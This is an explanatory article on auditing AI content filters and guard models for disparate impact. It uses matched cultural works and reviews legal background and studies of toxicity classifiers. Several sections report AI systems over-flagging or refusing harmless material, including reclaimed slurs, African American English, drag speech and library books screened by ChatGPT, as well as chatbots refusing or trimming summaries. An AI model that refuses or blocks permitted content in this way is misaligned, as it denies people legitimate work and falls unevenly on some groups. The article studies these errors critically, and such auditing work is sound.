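# Auditing AI content filters for disparate impact with matched songs, books and films

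## What content filters do and what a disparate-impact audit asks

A content filter is an automated system that flags, scores, blocks or refuses text based on its content. Companies that run chatbots and social platforms use filters to keep out threats, slurs, sexual material and instructions for crime, and language model developers use them to choose training documents. An audit for disparate impact tests whether a filter's decisions fall more heavily on one group of people than on another, whatever its makers intended.

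One way to run such an audit is to give the filter published songs, books, films and television scripts, chosen in pairs. The works in each pair differ in group association, meaning the auditor's stated ground for tying a work to a group, which can be its creator, subject, language variety or audience. The auditor matches the works as closely as possible in other relevant respects. If the filter keeps flagging the works on one side of the pairs and passing those on the other, the auditor has reason to suspect the filter rather than the writing.

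### Four kinds of filter

The simplest filter is a word list. A program compares each word of a text with a list of banned terms and flags the text if any match. Word lists cost almost nothing to run, and anyone can see why a text was flagged, but they ignore context, so a list that flags a slur in a threat also flags it in a memoir that quotes the threat.

A scoring classifier is a statistical model trained on many thousands of texts labelled by human raters. It gives each new text a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the operator chooses a threshold above which a text counts as a violation. A lyric that scores 0.72 is flagged at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.8. Two companies that use the same classifier with different thresholds can therefore flag different writers' work, so an auditor has to record the threshold as well as the scores.

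A guard model is a language model trained or prompted to judge whether text breaks a content policy. The operator writes the policy in ordinary prose, for instance that graphic violence is acceptable in fiction but not in a message to a real person, and can change a rule by editing a paragraph. The guard model returns a verdict, often with the name of the rule the text broke. Only a test can show whether it applies the exception for fiction equally to a rap lyric and a murder ballad.

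Sometimes the model that writes the answers also does the filtering, because it has been trained to decline certain requests. A teacher who asks a chatbot to summarise a violent chapter may get a full summary, a refusal, or a summary that leaves out the violence. These refusals come without a score, and the auditor has to decide whether a summary that leaves out the violence counts as a refusal.

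Operators filter what users type, what the model writes back, and the documents used for training. Word lists and small classifiers suit training data because a developer may have billions of documents to screen. Guard models mostly check conversations, before the user's message reaches the model or before the reply reaches the user. The filter's placement affects who notices a mistake. A user can complain about a blocked message, but a novelist will probably never find out that a filter dropped her book from a training set. The model then learns a little less about how people like her write.

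### False positives and false negatives

An auditor needs a reference label to call a filter's decision a mistake. This label is an outside judgement, such as an age rating, of whether the text deserved a flag. A false positive is a text that the filter flags even though it is acceptable under the reference label. A false negative is a text that the filter passes even though it is unacceptable under the reference label.

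| Reference label | Filter flags | Filter passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 24 (false positives) | 136 | 160 |
| Unacceptable | 30 | 10 (false negatives) | 40 |

The false positive rate is the share of acceptable texts that the filter flags, here 24 of 160, or 15%. The false negative rate is the share of unacceptable texts that it misses, here 10 of 40, or 25%. The false positive rate is easily confused with the share of flags that were mistaken, which is much larger in this example (24 of 54, or 44%). If the filter flags texts that score above a threshold, raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate and raises the false negative rate.

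Now suppose that half of the 160 acceptable songs come from artists in one group and half from artists in another, and that 18 of the 24 false positives are songs by the first group. The false positive rate is then 22.5% for the first group and 7.5% for the second, a threefold gap that the overall rate of 15% does not show. Audits of published works mostly measure false positives, since the public already accepts most of those works. False negatives can burden a group too, as when a filter catches abuse against one religion and passes the same abuse against another, but published novels are poorly suited to finding such errors.

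### The legal idea and its three steps

The concept of disparate impact, in which a neutral rule falls more heavily on one group, comes from US employment law. In the Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971), 13 Black workers at a power station in Draper, North Carolina, challenged their employer's requirements for better jobs. Before Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 took effect, the company had employed Black workers only in its Labor Department, where the highest wage was lower than the lowest wage in the plant's other operating departments. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII took effect, the company added two aptitude tests to its existing requirement of a high-school diploma. The passing scores were close to the national median for high-school graduates, so the tests would have screened out about half of them. White employees hired before the diploma rule continued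 to do the work satisfactorily.

The lower courts found no discriminatory purpose behind the tests or the diploma rule, so the Court of Appeals concluded that the company had not broken the law. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that Title VII also forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", unless the employer can show that they are related to job performance.

Disparate impact is different from intentional discrimination, which lawyers call disparate treatment. To prove disparate treatment, a plaintiff has to show that the employer acted because of race, sex or another protected trait. The US Constitution prohibits only intentional discrimination. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a neutral law is not invalid merely because it affects more people of one race. An engineer discriminates intentionally by adding the names of a group's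 organisations to a filter's word list in order to silence the group's members. The problem is disparate impact if the engineer trains a classifier in good faith and later learns that it gives higher scores to African American English (a rule-governed variety of English spoken by many Black Americans).

Congress wrote the legal test for disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department Office of Legal Counsel opinion, sets out its three steps. The plaintiff must first show that a particular employment practice causes a disparity. The employer may then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

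In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed out that most cannery hands were nonwhite and most other employees were white. The Supreme Court held that such percentages were not enough, because many innocent causes can produce them, and that plaintiffs had to identify the particular practice responsible. Auditors of filters face the same difficulty. If a chatbot seldom quotes Black novelists, the cause might be a filter, the training data, or what users ask for. Running matched pairs of works through one filter is a way to isolate the filter's effect.

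The other two steps apply less directly to filters. A justification might be that the current threshold catches real threats that a looser one would miss, and an alternative might be a different threshold, a reworded policy or another vendor's product. To compare alternatives, an auditor needs to know about false negatives as well as false positives, because a filter that flags nothing has no gap between groups but misses every real threat.

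### Where the law stands now

Since 2025 the federal government has worked to get rid of disparate-impact liability. President Trump's executive order of 23 April 2025, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), made it federal policy to eliminate such liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" and told every agency to give its enforcement low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, dropped its pending disparate-impact cases within about a month, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* (2026). In January 2026 the housing department proposed withdrawing its disparate-impact rules, as Lehman (2026) explains in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August, according to Berry's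 *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026). National Law Review noted that the EEOC also planned a final rule for November 2026 to withdraw the interpretive parts of its 1978 guidelines on hiring tests. Those guidelines contain the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb for how large a gap in selection rates should count as evidence of disparate impact.

The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of June 2026 is the fullest statement of the government's case. The Office argues that liability for effects alone pushes employers to make decisions by race. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, feared a disparate-impact suit, so it threw out the results of a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better than others. The Supreme Court ruled that this was itself illegal discrimination. On the Office's reading, courts should find disparate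 impact only where the effects point strongly to hidden intent, and an employer's justification need only be rational.

Epstein Becker Green's lawyers point out that that opinion binds only the EEOC. Congress has not amended Title VII, and workers can still sue under the disparate-impact rule, even though the federal agencies that used to enforce it have mostly stopped. Several states also have their own versions, and New York and New Jersey broadened theirs in December 2025.

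The argument from *Ricci* does bear on how to act on the results of a filter audit. An operator who sets a looser threshold for Black writers treats people differently by race. Retraining the classifier on better labels for everyone looks much safer, though the Office of Legal Counsel would object even to a neutral change if its purpose was to alter the racial balance. The operator's best answer would be that the purpose was to correct errors. The operator can give that answer only if the audit measured errors against a reference label instead of just counting flags.

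Audits of songs and novels borrow the concept of disparate impact from discrimination law, but that law may not apply to the filtering they examine. Title VII covers employment, which does not include a chatbot's refusal to quote a lyric. The statutes also protect people, while the audits compare works associated with different groups, and it is hard to say which protected person is harmed when a filter flags a white author's novel about a Black family. The law comes closest to applying in public school libraries, because Title VI of the same Act bars racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. But in July 2026 the Education Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI rules, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). An audit can therefore find that a filter burdens one group's works more than another's even if no one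 has broken the law.

### Why use published works

An editor or producer has already approved any published work, a lawyer has often checked it, and the public has bought or watched it. When a filter flags a book that libraries have held for thirty years, somebody has to explain why, which nobody has to do for an anonymous post. Publication does not make a work suitable for every audience, and a filter for a children's app may be right to block a novel that adults read without complaint. Films, television programmes and some recordings help here because they carry age ratings or content warnings from outside the audit. Catalogues also record who made a work, when, and in what genre, so the auditor does not have to guess a writer's background from spelling or slang.

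Cultural works also test abilities that a filter hardly needs for social media posts. A post may be thirty words long and mean roughly what it appears to mean. A novel can be a hundred thousand words long, and most of the threats in it come from characters. In a lyric, a gun may be a boast, a memory or a figure of speech. A filter that works well on posts may therefore do badly on cultural works.

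The drawback of using famous works is that a well-known book may appear many times in a language model's training data, along with reviews of it and arguments about it, so the model can judge the book by its reputation without examining the text.

### ChatGPT in the school library

In 2023, the school district in Mason City, Iowa, used ChatGPT to help decide which books to remove. A new state law, Senate File 496, required every book available to students to be "age appropriate" and free of any description of a sex act. Bridgette Exman, an assistant superintendent, said in a statement to The Gazette (2023) that it was "simply not feasible" to read every book. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Why This School District Used A.I*, staff compiled a list of commonly challenged books and took off those that were controversial for reasons other than sex. Fortune (2023) reported that they then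 asked ChatGPT whether each remaining book contained "a description or depiction of a sex act" and removed it if the answer was yes. They removed nineteen books, including Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* and Buzz Bissinger's *Friday Night Lights*.

ChatGPT acted here as a guard model with a one-line policy that made no allowance for literary merit. The question gave the title but none of the text, so the answer depended on what the model had already learned about the book. *Beloved* contains sexual scenes, so a yes was arguably correct under the wording of the Iowa law. A librarian who thinks the novel is suitable for seventeen-year-olds would call the same answer a false positive. Improving the filter would not resolve this difference, because the correct reference label depends on whether the law's standard or the librarian's is used.

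The Mason City removals cannot establish whether AI screening falls harder on some groups. It may well do so, and the introduction to Just Security's *The Dangers of Using AI to Ban Books*, a podcast episode with a lawyer from the Brennan Center, states that it disproportionately flags content about women and marginalised communities. *Iowa's Book Ban Implementation Illustrates How New Tech Enables Bad Policy*, from the privacy group EPIC, reports that 50 commonly assigned books were assessed, which makes the removal rate 38%. According to Smithsonian Magazine, however, the district started from commonly challenged books. If so, campaigners had picked the candidates before the district asked ChatGPT anything, and any tilt in the removals might come from their choices. Isolating ChatGPT's contribution would have required asking it the same question about books with similar sexual content by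 other kinds of author.

Districts have since tried AI screening on a much larger scale. K-12 Dive reported that New Braunfels, Texas, temporarily closed its middle and high school libraries while it reviewed more than 195,000 books and other resources under a new state law, using AI software to help. The Authors Guild objects that AI cannot read for nuance or literary merit as a librarian can. It also objects that AI often draws on online lists of banned books, so a book's removal in one district counts as evidence against it in the next. An audit could check the first objection because it is about performance. The second is strong against a system that receives only titles and weaker against one that receives the full text.

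In July 2026, the Council of the American Library Association adopted its *Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Libraries*, which covers AI tools in general. Under the guidance, libraries should adopt an AI tool only where they can document a clear benefit and adequate safeguards. Declining or withdrawing a tool is "an affirmative professional choice", appropriate when a library cannot control the risks to intellectual freedom, equity or accuracy, among other things. The text that went to the Council, *ALA Guidance on AI Use* (2026), also calls on libraries to define meaningful human review and say who does it. A school library that wanted to meet this standard with a book-screening tool would need to know how often the tool wrongly flags books and whose books those are.

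## Lessons from earlier audits of toxicity classifiers

A toxicity classifier is a scoring classifier trained to recognise rude, abusive or hateful comments. Researchers have audited such classifiers for group differences since about 2017, nearly always on texts of a few dozen words or fewer. The figures in the studies published between 2017 and 2021 are outdated because they describe an older generation of software, but each study exposed an auditing problem that can also affect audits of novels or songs.

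### Identity words raise scores by themselves

Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Alphabet, makes Perspective API, which scores the toxicity of comments that websites send to it. The company trained early classifiers on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Human raters had marked a comment as toxic if it was rude or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. The models gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man".

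Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced false positives on identity words to the training data. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, and there were too few harmless uses for the models to learn that the word itself was not toxic. To measure the effect, the team wrote sentence templates with a gap for an identity word, some harmless ("I am a ___ person, ask me anything") and some hostile ("I hate all ___"). Filling the gaps produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Only the identity word changed within a template, so any difference in false positive rate between two words had to come from the words. This kind of substitution is one way to build matched pairs.

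The team then added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected identity words, and retrained the model. The sum of the absolute differences between each word's false positive rate and the overall rate fell by 29%. Adding the same number of randomly chosen passages did not reduce this sum, so the improvement came from the identity words rather than the extra data. The retrained model ranked ordinary comments by toxicity as well as before. An operator who defends a biased filter as the only effective one would therefore need to justify that claim.

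Toxic comments tended to be short, and the models were sensitive to length, so Dixon and colleagues had to match the length of the added passages to that of the comments. Length matters more for long works than it did for comments, and a classifier may respond to the length of a verse or chapter as well as to its words.

Templates are unlike what people write, and they test only how a classifier treats texts about a group, not how it treats texts by the group's members. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019), by members of the same team, used a large set of real online comments instead.

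### Human labels carry the bias

The template study treated the raters' labels as correct. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined such labels in two widely used collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets. Nobody had recorded the users' race, so the researchers used a statistical model to estimate, from each tweet's words, the probability that it was in African American English. The higher that probability, the more often annotators had labelled the tweet offensive (a correlation of 0.42 in the smaller collection) or abusive (0.35 in the larger).

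Classifiers trained on these labels learned the same pattern. Among tweets that annotators had not labeled offensive, the classifier trained on the smaller collection flagged 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, against 9.0% of those in the English that the model associated with white users. For the "abusive" label in the larger collection, the false positive rates were 26.0% and 4.5%. These disparities did not show up in overall accuracy. The first classifier was more accurate on African American English (94.3% against 87.5%), presumably because annotators had labeled most of those tweets offensive and it had learned to do the same.

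These false positive rates may well be too low, because the annotators' labels served as the reference. When an annotator wrongly called a harmless tweet offensive and the classifier flagged it, the flag counted as correct.

The researchers also ran an experiment in which paid online workers rated 1,351 tweets. Some workers saw only the tweet, some also saw its likely dialect, and others were asked to think about the author's likely race. For tweets in African American English, workers with no extra information said in 42.5% of ratings that the tweet could offend someone. The figure fell to 33.1% among workers who saw the dialect and 30.1% among those asked to think about race. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment shows that labels depend on what raters know about the speaker, but not which set of labels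 is right.

Toxicity ratings also vary with annotators' own beliefs. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) summarises a 2022 follow-up by Sap and others, which found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

Dialect is an imperfect proxy for race, because many Black Americans seldom write in African American English and some people who are not Black do. Sap and colleagues therefore ran their classifiers on 5.4 million tweets from survey participants who had stated their race. The classifier trained on the smaller collection labelled tweets by African American participants offensive 1.5 times as often as tweets by white participants. When the researchers sorted a different set of tweets by inferred dialect, the ratio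 was more than two. An audit that selects texts by dialect and reports the result as a gap between races will probably overstate that gap.

### Vocabulary explains part of the gap

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, tested whether the classifiers were simply reacting to swear words that one group used more. They trained a word-counting classifier on each of five tweet collections and applied all five to 1.1 million tweets from users whose language resembled African American English and 14.5 million from users whose language resembled that of white Americans. They then repeated the comparison using only tweets that contained the n-word spelled with a final "a", which appeared fifteen times as often in the first group's tweets, and again using only tweets that contained the b-word.

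Each ratio in the table is the rate at which a classifier applied a label to the first group's tweets, divided by its rate for the second group's. A ratio of 1 means the two rates were equal.

| Training collection and label | All tweets | Tweets with the n-word | Tweets with the b-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24,783 tweets, "hate speech" | 2.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 24,783 tweets, "offensive" | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
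| 20,360 tweets, "harassment" | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 91,951 tweets, "hate speech" | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| 91,951 tweets, "abusive" | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Most of the gaps shrink, a few reverse and one grows, so vocabulary accounts for much of the raw difference but not all of it. Some of the equal rates are also uninformative. The classifier flagged about 99% of tweets with the b-word as "offensive" in both groups, which gives a ratio of 1.0, but an audit cannot detect a difference in treatment when a filter flags nearly everything.

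Davidson and colleagues point out that they had no independent labels for abuse or race. Comparing only texts that share a keyword is also a crude statistical control, because all the other words can still differ. It also removes a difference that an auditor may want to keep, since vocabulary is part of what makes African American English a distinct variety.

The same study suggests that having experts label the data is not enough to prevent bias. Feminist and anti-racism activists, presumed to be experts, had labelled one of the five collections, but the classifier trained on their labels still called the first group's tweets sexist almost twice as often as the second group's.

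### Speaker and context change meaning

*Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) used Perspective API to score tweets by prominent American drag queens. A significant number of the queens' accounts scored as more toxic than the accounts of white nationalists. Drag queens trade elaborate insults as play, which linguists call mock impoliteness and regard as a way for LGBTQ people to practise coping with hostility.

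The comparison is striking, but the two sets of accounts are not matched on topic, audience or tone. Jigsaw designed the score to measure rudeness, and a white nationalist can write politely, so the ranking partly reflects the score working as designed. The finding is strongest as evidence against using a toxicity score to decide whose speech does harm.

The information needed to judge an insult in a film or song may lie outside the text. A scene in which two friends insult each other reads differently to someone who has watched the previous hour. If the reference label comes from people who saw the whole film but the filter receives only one page of the script, the audit measures the effect of missing context as well as any bias in the filter.

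### Five commercial services in 2024

Most of this early work used classifiers that researchers built themselves. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested services that companies sell or give away to other businesses. Between March and August 2024, they sent about five million queries to products from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and to Perspective API. They used four existing test sets of hateful and harmless texts. The table shows the false positive rate followed by the false negative rate for three of the services.

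| Test set | Perspective API | Amazon Comprehend | Google Natural Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments (longer online comments) | 3.3% / 20.9% | 7.5% / 8.1% | 58.4% / 1.8% |
| HateXplain (short, explicit posts) | 42.3% / 20.6% | 44.2% / 20.0% | 76.8% / 4.0% |
| SBIC (posts with implied stereotypes) | 21.8% / 55.0% | 12.9% / 25.1% | 50.3% / 22.4% |
| ToxiGen (implied hate, partly machine-written) | 1.2% / 75.4% | 7.2% / 51.9% | 39.1% / 35.5% |

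Perspective's false positive rate ranged from 1.2% to 42.3% depending on the test set, so a filter has no single false positive rate. Perspective did best on Civil Comments, which was published by its own developer, Jigsaw. A vendor's own accuracy figures are therefore a poor guide to how its product will treat lyrics.

The researchers also swapped identity words in real and template sentences, replacing a minority group's name with the corresponding majority's. Most minority words raised the score, and "gay" had a particularly large effect, seven years after Jigsaw's team had described the problem. But words for Latino people often scored lower than "white". When the researchers tested the services on harmless and hateful texts about each group, Google's performed worst. It labelled 385 of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people toxic, although only 200 were.

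Two of the researchers then read a sample of the supposed mistakes and judged that 13% of Perspective's false positives and 10% of OpenAI's were hateful. They could not decide about roughly another tenth. Test-set labels are wrong often enough to explain a small gap between groups.

### The retirement of Perspective API

Perspective API was the standard tool in this field for years. It was free, and Hartmann and colleagues found it the best documented of the five services. Its users included the New York Times and Vox Media, and in 2021 it handled 500 million requests a day. Researchers used its scores to measure abuse on whole platforms, often assuming the scores were correct.

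Jigsaw is now retiring the service, as Chance and Chang (2026) note in *Policy Over Purpose*, and platforms are turning to guard models. Once it closes, nobody will be able to repeat the drag queen study on new tweets or compare a lyric's current score with a similar lyric's score from 2021. Strict replication was already doubtful because Jigsaw did not disclose which version of the model had produced a score, so a different result might have come from a change in the model.

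Audits that trained their own classifiers on published tweets are easier to reproduce, since anyone with the data can rebuild the classifiers. Training data can also stay in use after a classification service closes. Dolma, a recipe for preparing language model training data, includes a toxicity classifier trained on comments from Jigsaw's dataset. Any bias in how raters labeled those comments can still affect which documents a new model learns from.

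Auditors who want others to be able to check their work should include at least one filter with downloadable weights and save every text, score, threshold and version number. Commercial filters are still worth testing because people use them, but each result describes the product only as it was on the date of the test.

### Reclaimed slurs and guard models

People sometimes reclaim a slur aimed at their own group, using it as a mark of pride or friendship. Older classifiers handled these uses badly. HateCheck, a test suite from 2021, contrasts hostile uses of "queer" with sentences such as "We fought hard for queer rights." According to Sabadin and colleagues, the four models in the original test classified only 18% to 40% of the reclaimed uses correctly, although they handled ordinary swearing almost perfectly.

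Guard models can still misjudge slurs, even though their ability to read a policy and weigh context should help. Chance and Chang tested four moderation systems and four general-purpose language models on 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the b-word and the homophobic f-word. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post. Across all three slurs, the systems' agreement with the community ranged from -0.10 to 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For the n-word, nearly every system scored below zero, and the highest score was 0.04. WildGuard, a guard model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed example and almost every hostile one.

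Some of this failure comes from the test. WildGuard is built to decide whether a user's request to a chatbot is harmful, and it cannot label posts "reclaimed" or "derogatory". The researchers therefore counted each "harmful request" verdict as "derogatory", even though the posts were not requests. They acknowledge this and warn against concluding that the systems fail at their intended tasks. But a platform that uses WildGuard to screen posts would still face the same failures.

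The human judges were told to assume that the author belonged to the group, but the basic prompt for the models did not mention the author. A model that assumed the author was an outsider was therefore answering a different question. A fuller prompt, which added the assumption and definitions, helped GPT-4o and some others but made Llama 3 and WildChat worse, so missing information cannot be the whole explanation.

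When Chance and Chang added a sentence to the policy telling Google's guard model ShieldGemma that reclaimed language was not a violation, its average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for hostile ones. They describe this as a uniform shift that did not improve the model's judgement. The larger drop for reclaimed posts suggests slightly more than a uniform shift, but the change also made the model more likely to miss real abuse.

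The ranking of individual systems is unreliable because it rests on 100 posts per slur. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and the strongest current ones may classify these posts much better. The near-zero agreement on the n-word is harder to dismiss because it recurs across almost every system tested.

### Counting both kinds of error

Sabadin and colleagues ran five openly available systems on HateCheck and its versions in ten other languages. They measured how often each system flagged harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as a reply that quotes an insult to condemn it, and how often it missed hateful sentences that contain no slur or swear word.

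One word list flagged none of the harmless Hindi sentences, but only because the test sentences used the Latin alphabet and the list's Hindi entries did not. It missed all of the hateful Hindi sentences for the same reason. A much more capable system, the larger of two Qwen3Guard models from Alibaba, flagged 19.9% of harmless sentences in Hindi and 26.2% in English, but missed 77.1% of hateful sentences in Hindi and 8.6% in English. An audit that counted only false positives would have concluded that the model served Hindi speakers better than English speakers.

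PolyGuard, a multilingual guard model, flagged 69.0% of harmless Arabic sentences, a higher rate than in any other language. It also missed 15.9% of hateful Arabic sentences, compared with 0.7% of those in English.

The three authors work for or advise a company that sells an alternative approach to moderation, though they tested none of its products. Their test sentences are artificial, and the guard models were again judging posts instead of requests. Even so, the study is a clear example of how much results depend on the way a system's output is converted into a yes or no. Qwen3Guard labels text "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial". In ten of the languages, the smaller model flagged between 40% and 50% of harmless sentences when only "unsafe" counted as a flag, and between 78% and 85% when "controversial" counted too.

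### Training-data filters compared with guard models

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared four training-data filters with three guard models on sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Among sentences that at least one training-data filter had flagged, Meta's Llama Guard flagged 38.1% of those mentioning transgender people, compared with 21.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. It flagged 30.1% of those mentioning women and 19.4% of those mentioning men. A word list of sexual terms showed similar gaps, and two of the guard models agreed with that list fairly closely (a kappa of about 0.5).

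Some of the flagged sentences came from writing about culture. One described a Black woman singing about sex in the early 1970s, and another praised a drag queen character. The researchers' annotators would have kept both.

The study's most striking figure is its least reliable evidence of bias. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of sentences mentioning Central Americans, against 26.2% for other regions. But 99.3% of the sentences mentioning Central Americans also contained a word from the list of sexual terms. They may have come largely from pornographic or escort advertising, in which case the filter was reacting to the type of page rather than to the mention of Central Americans. The researchers did not match sentences on content, so the data cannot show whether this explains the gap. The smaller gaps for women and transgender people are open to the same objection.

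Two linguistics students annotated 500 sentences, chosen to include many on which the systems disagreed. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the training-data filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guard models flagged. The students' agreement with each other was moderate, and these percentages do not estimate how often filters are wrong across the web.

### Design rules for long works

An auditor of published works should link works to a group in only one way within each comparison. A novel about a gay couple tests how a filter treats a subject, while a gay novelist's book about sailing tests how it treats a creator. When the link is through the creator, the auditor should identify the creator's group from their public statements, not from dialect.

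Age ratings need the same scrutiny as the labels on tweets, because people assign both. The auditor can ask people who know the tradition to judge a sample of the works, giving them the whole song or scene and telling them who made it. If their judgements differ from the official ratings more for one group's works than for another's, the audit should report the gap between the groups under both the official ratings and the new judgements.

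An audit should also report any gap twice, once for all the works and once for works with similar vocabulary. The corpus should include some material that deserves a flag, because otherwise an auditor can't tell a fair filter from one that cannot process a group's language at all.

The auditor should give each filter the task it was built for and record its original answer before converting it into a flag. If a guard model is built to judge requests, the auditor might give it "Summarise this chapter", followed by the chapter. If an answer such as "controversial" could count as either flagged or not flagged, the auditor should calculate the results both ways.

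Error rates measured on short posts do not show how often a filter will wrongly reject books. Comments in the Civil Comments test set average 48 words, and a 100,000-word novel contains about 2,000 passages of that length. A filter that wrongly flags one passage in a hundred would flag around twenty in each such novel, whoever wrote it. If a single flagged passage gets a book rejected, the filter will reject almost every novel of that length, and the audit will find no gap between groups.

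## Choosing the works and assigning them to groups

Before running a filter, an auditor has to decide which works to test, which group each one belongs to and which ones should pass. A careless choice in any of these decisions can produce a gap between groups that the filter did not cause, or hide a gap that it did cause.

### Sampling frames

A sampling frame is the list from which an auditor picks works. Audits of film and television have mostly used lists of popular titles. *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails* (Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues, 2024) used IMDb's 100 most-watched television shows, according to Penn Today. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2025) took the top 10,000 films and shows on The Movie Database (TMDB), an online catalogue, in the summer of 2024 and kept the English-language ones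 released in the United States.

Popular works are a sensible place to start because users probably ask chatbots about them more than about obscure ones. But popular works differ in content from the rest, and the difference may be larger for one group than for another. Betti, Abrate and Kaltenbrunner (2023), in *Large scale analysis of gender bias and sexism in song lyrics*, ran a classifier for sexist language over 377,808 English songs released between 1960 and 2009, then looked separately at those they could find in the Billboard Hot 100, the main US singles chart, and in its top 10.

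| Solo artists | All songs | Hot 100 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men's songs classed as sexist | 30.0% | 43.4% | 48.4% |
| Women's songs classed as sexist | 19.6% | 29.8% | 30.9% |
| Gap in percentage points | 10.4 | 13.6 | 17.5 |

If a filter flagged exactly the songs this classifier calls sexist, an auditor who sampled from the top 10 would report a much wider gap between men and women than one who sampled from the whole database. The exact figures are uncertain, because the researchers found fewer than half of the Hot 100 songs in their database and the classifier makes mistakes. When they checked it on 190 other lyrics, about a quarter of the songs it called sexist were not. But the pattern held when they moved the classifier's threshold.

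Release year can also skew the comparison. Women's share of chart songs rose sharply in the 1980s and fell back in the 2000s, while the share of men's chart songs classed as sexist kept rising and ended above 60%. A sample from the whole period would therefore tend to compare women's songs from around 1990 with men's songs from later years, when a larger share was classed as sexist. Drawing the same number of songs from each group in each year avoids this.

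A list of artists can mislead in the same way. Sticco (2026), in *Towards an LLM-based method for quantifying the sexual content in song lyrics*, collected 1,259 songs from the studio albums of 12 reggaeton artists and had a language model score their themes from 0 to 1. The fitted score for street crime fell from 0.18 in 2002 to 0.04 in 2025. But different artists were recording in different years, and when Sticco compared each artist only with that artist's own other songs, the decline was no longer distinguishable from zero.

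Books go through more rounds of selection before an auditor sees them. An agent, a publisher and a librarian must each accept a novel before it enters a library catalogue, and a jury also chooses the books on a prize list. If publishers had spent decades buying novels about violence and poverty from Black writers while buying every kind of novel from white writers, the available books would differ in content, and even a filter that treated similar passages identically would flag more of the Black writers' books. An audit should report that burden on Black writers, but it is not evidence that the filter treats similar books differently. A school catalogue can hide this difference in flagging if the district has already removed the books a filter would be most likely to flag.

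Larger databases reduce the influence of popularity, but works still drop out for other reasons. *Psychological Effects of Cultural Upheavals from Millions of Song Lyrics* (2026) started with more than 32 million lyrics. The researchers matched them by artist, title and duration to MusicBrainz, a public music encyclopedia, but could use only 3,064,753, partly because the analysis required a release date. Obscure artists probably have the thinnest records and so drop out most often. Requiring gender information removes still more works. Betti and colleagues discarded every solo artist whose gender the database did not record, and every band with even one such member. An auditor should publish the number of works from each group that survive each step, because uneven losses are nearly impossible to detect later without those counts.

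### Creator, subject, language variety and audience

An audit measures different things depending on how it assigns works to groups. Grouping by creator shows whose writing a filter suppresses, so it is the natural choice for auditing training-data filters. If a filter receives only the text, then unless it recognises a famous work, any difference in how it treats groups of creators must come from what they write about or how they write.

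Auditors also need to define "creator." Betti and colleagues classified songs by the gender of the performer rather than the songwriter, so a song with lyrics by a man counts as a woman's song if a woman sings it. This works for studying what audiences hear, but not for studying whose words a filter blocks. Films need a similar definition, because the writer and director may be different people.

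By grouping works by subject, an auditor can test which people and experiences a filter makes hard to write about. This suits an audit of a chatbot that helps people write stories. Stranisci and colleagues assigned sentences to groups according to the identities they mentioned. That is reasonable for single sentences but not for novels, because 100,000 words will mention most groups somewhere. For novels, the auditor needs a stricter rule, such as requiring that a main character belong to the group.

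Grouping works by language variety tests whether a filter penalises a way of speaking, whoever uses it. Werner (2019), in *Assessing hip-hop discourse*, compared rap lyrics with African American English and did not find a complete match, so rap is an imperfect stand-in for it. Rappers style their lyrics, some more than others, to project a street identity. Werner's 15 artists also include Eminem, who is white. If an audit sorted these songs by genre and presented the result as a comparison of Black and white artists, it would put him in the wrong group. If it presented the result as a comparison of dialects, it would partly be measuring the style rappers adopt for their lyrics.

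Works can be grouped by audience to show which readers or listeners lose access to works they value. Audience is the hardest basis for grouping to document because few catalogues record who reads a book. Marketing categories such as Christian fiction give some evidence, but they record the publisher's intended readers rather than the actual ones.

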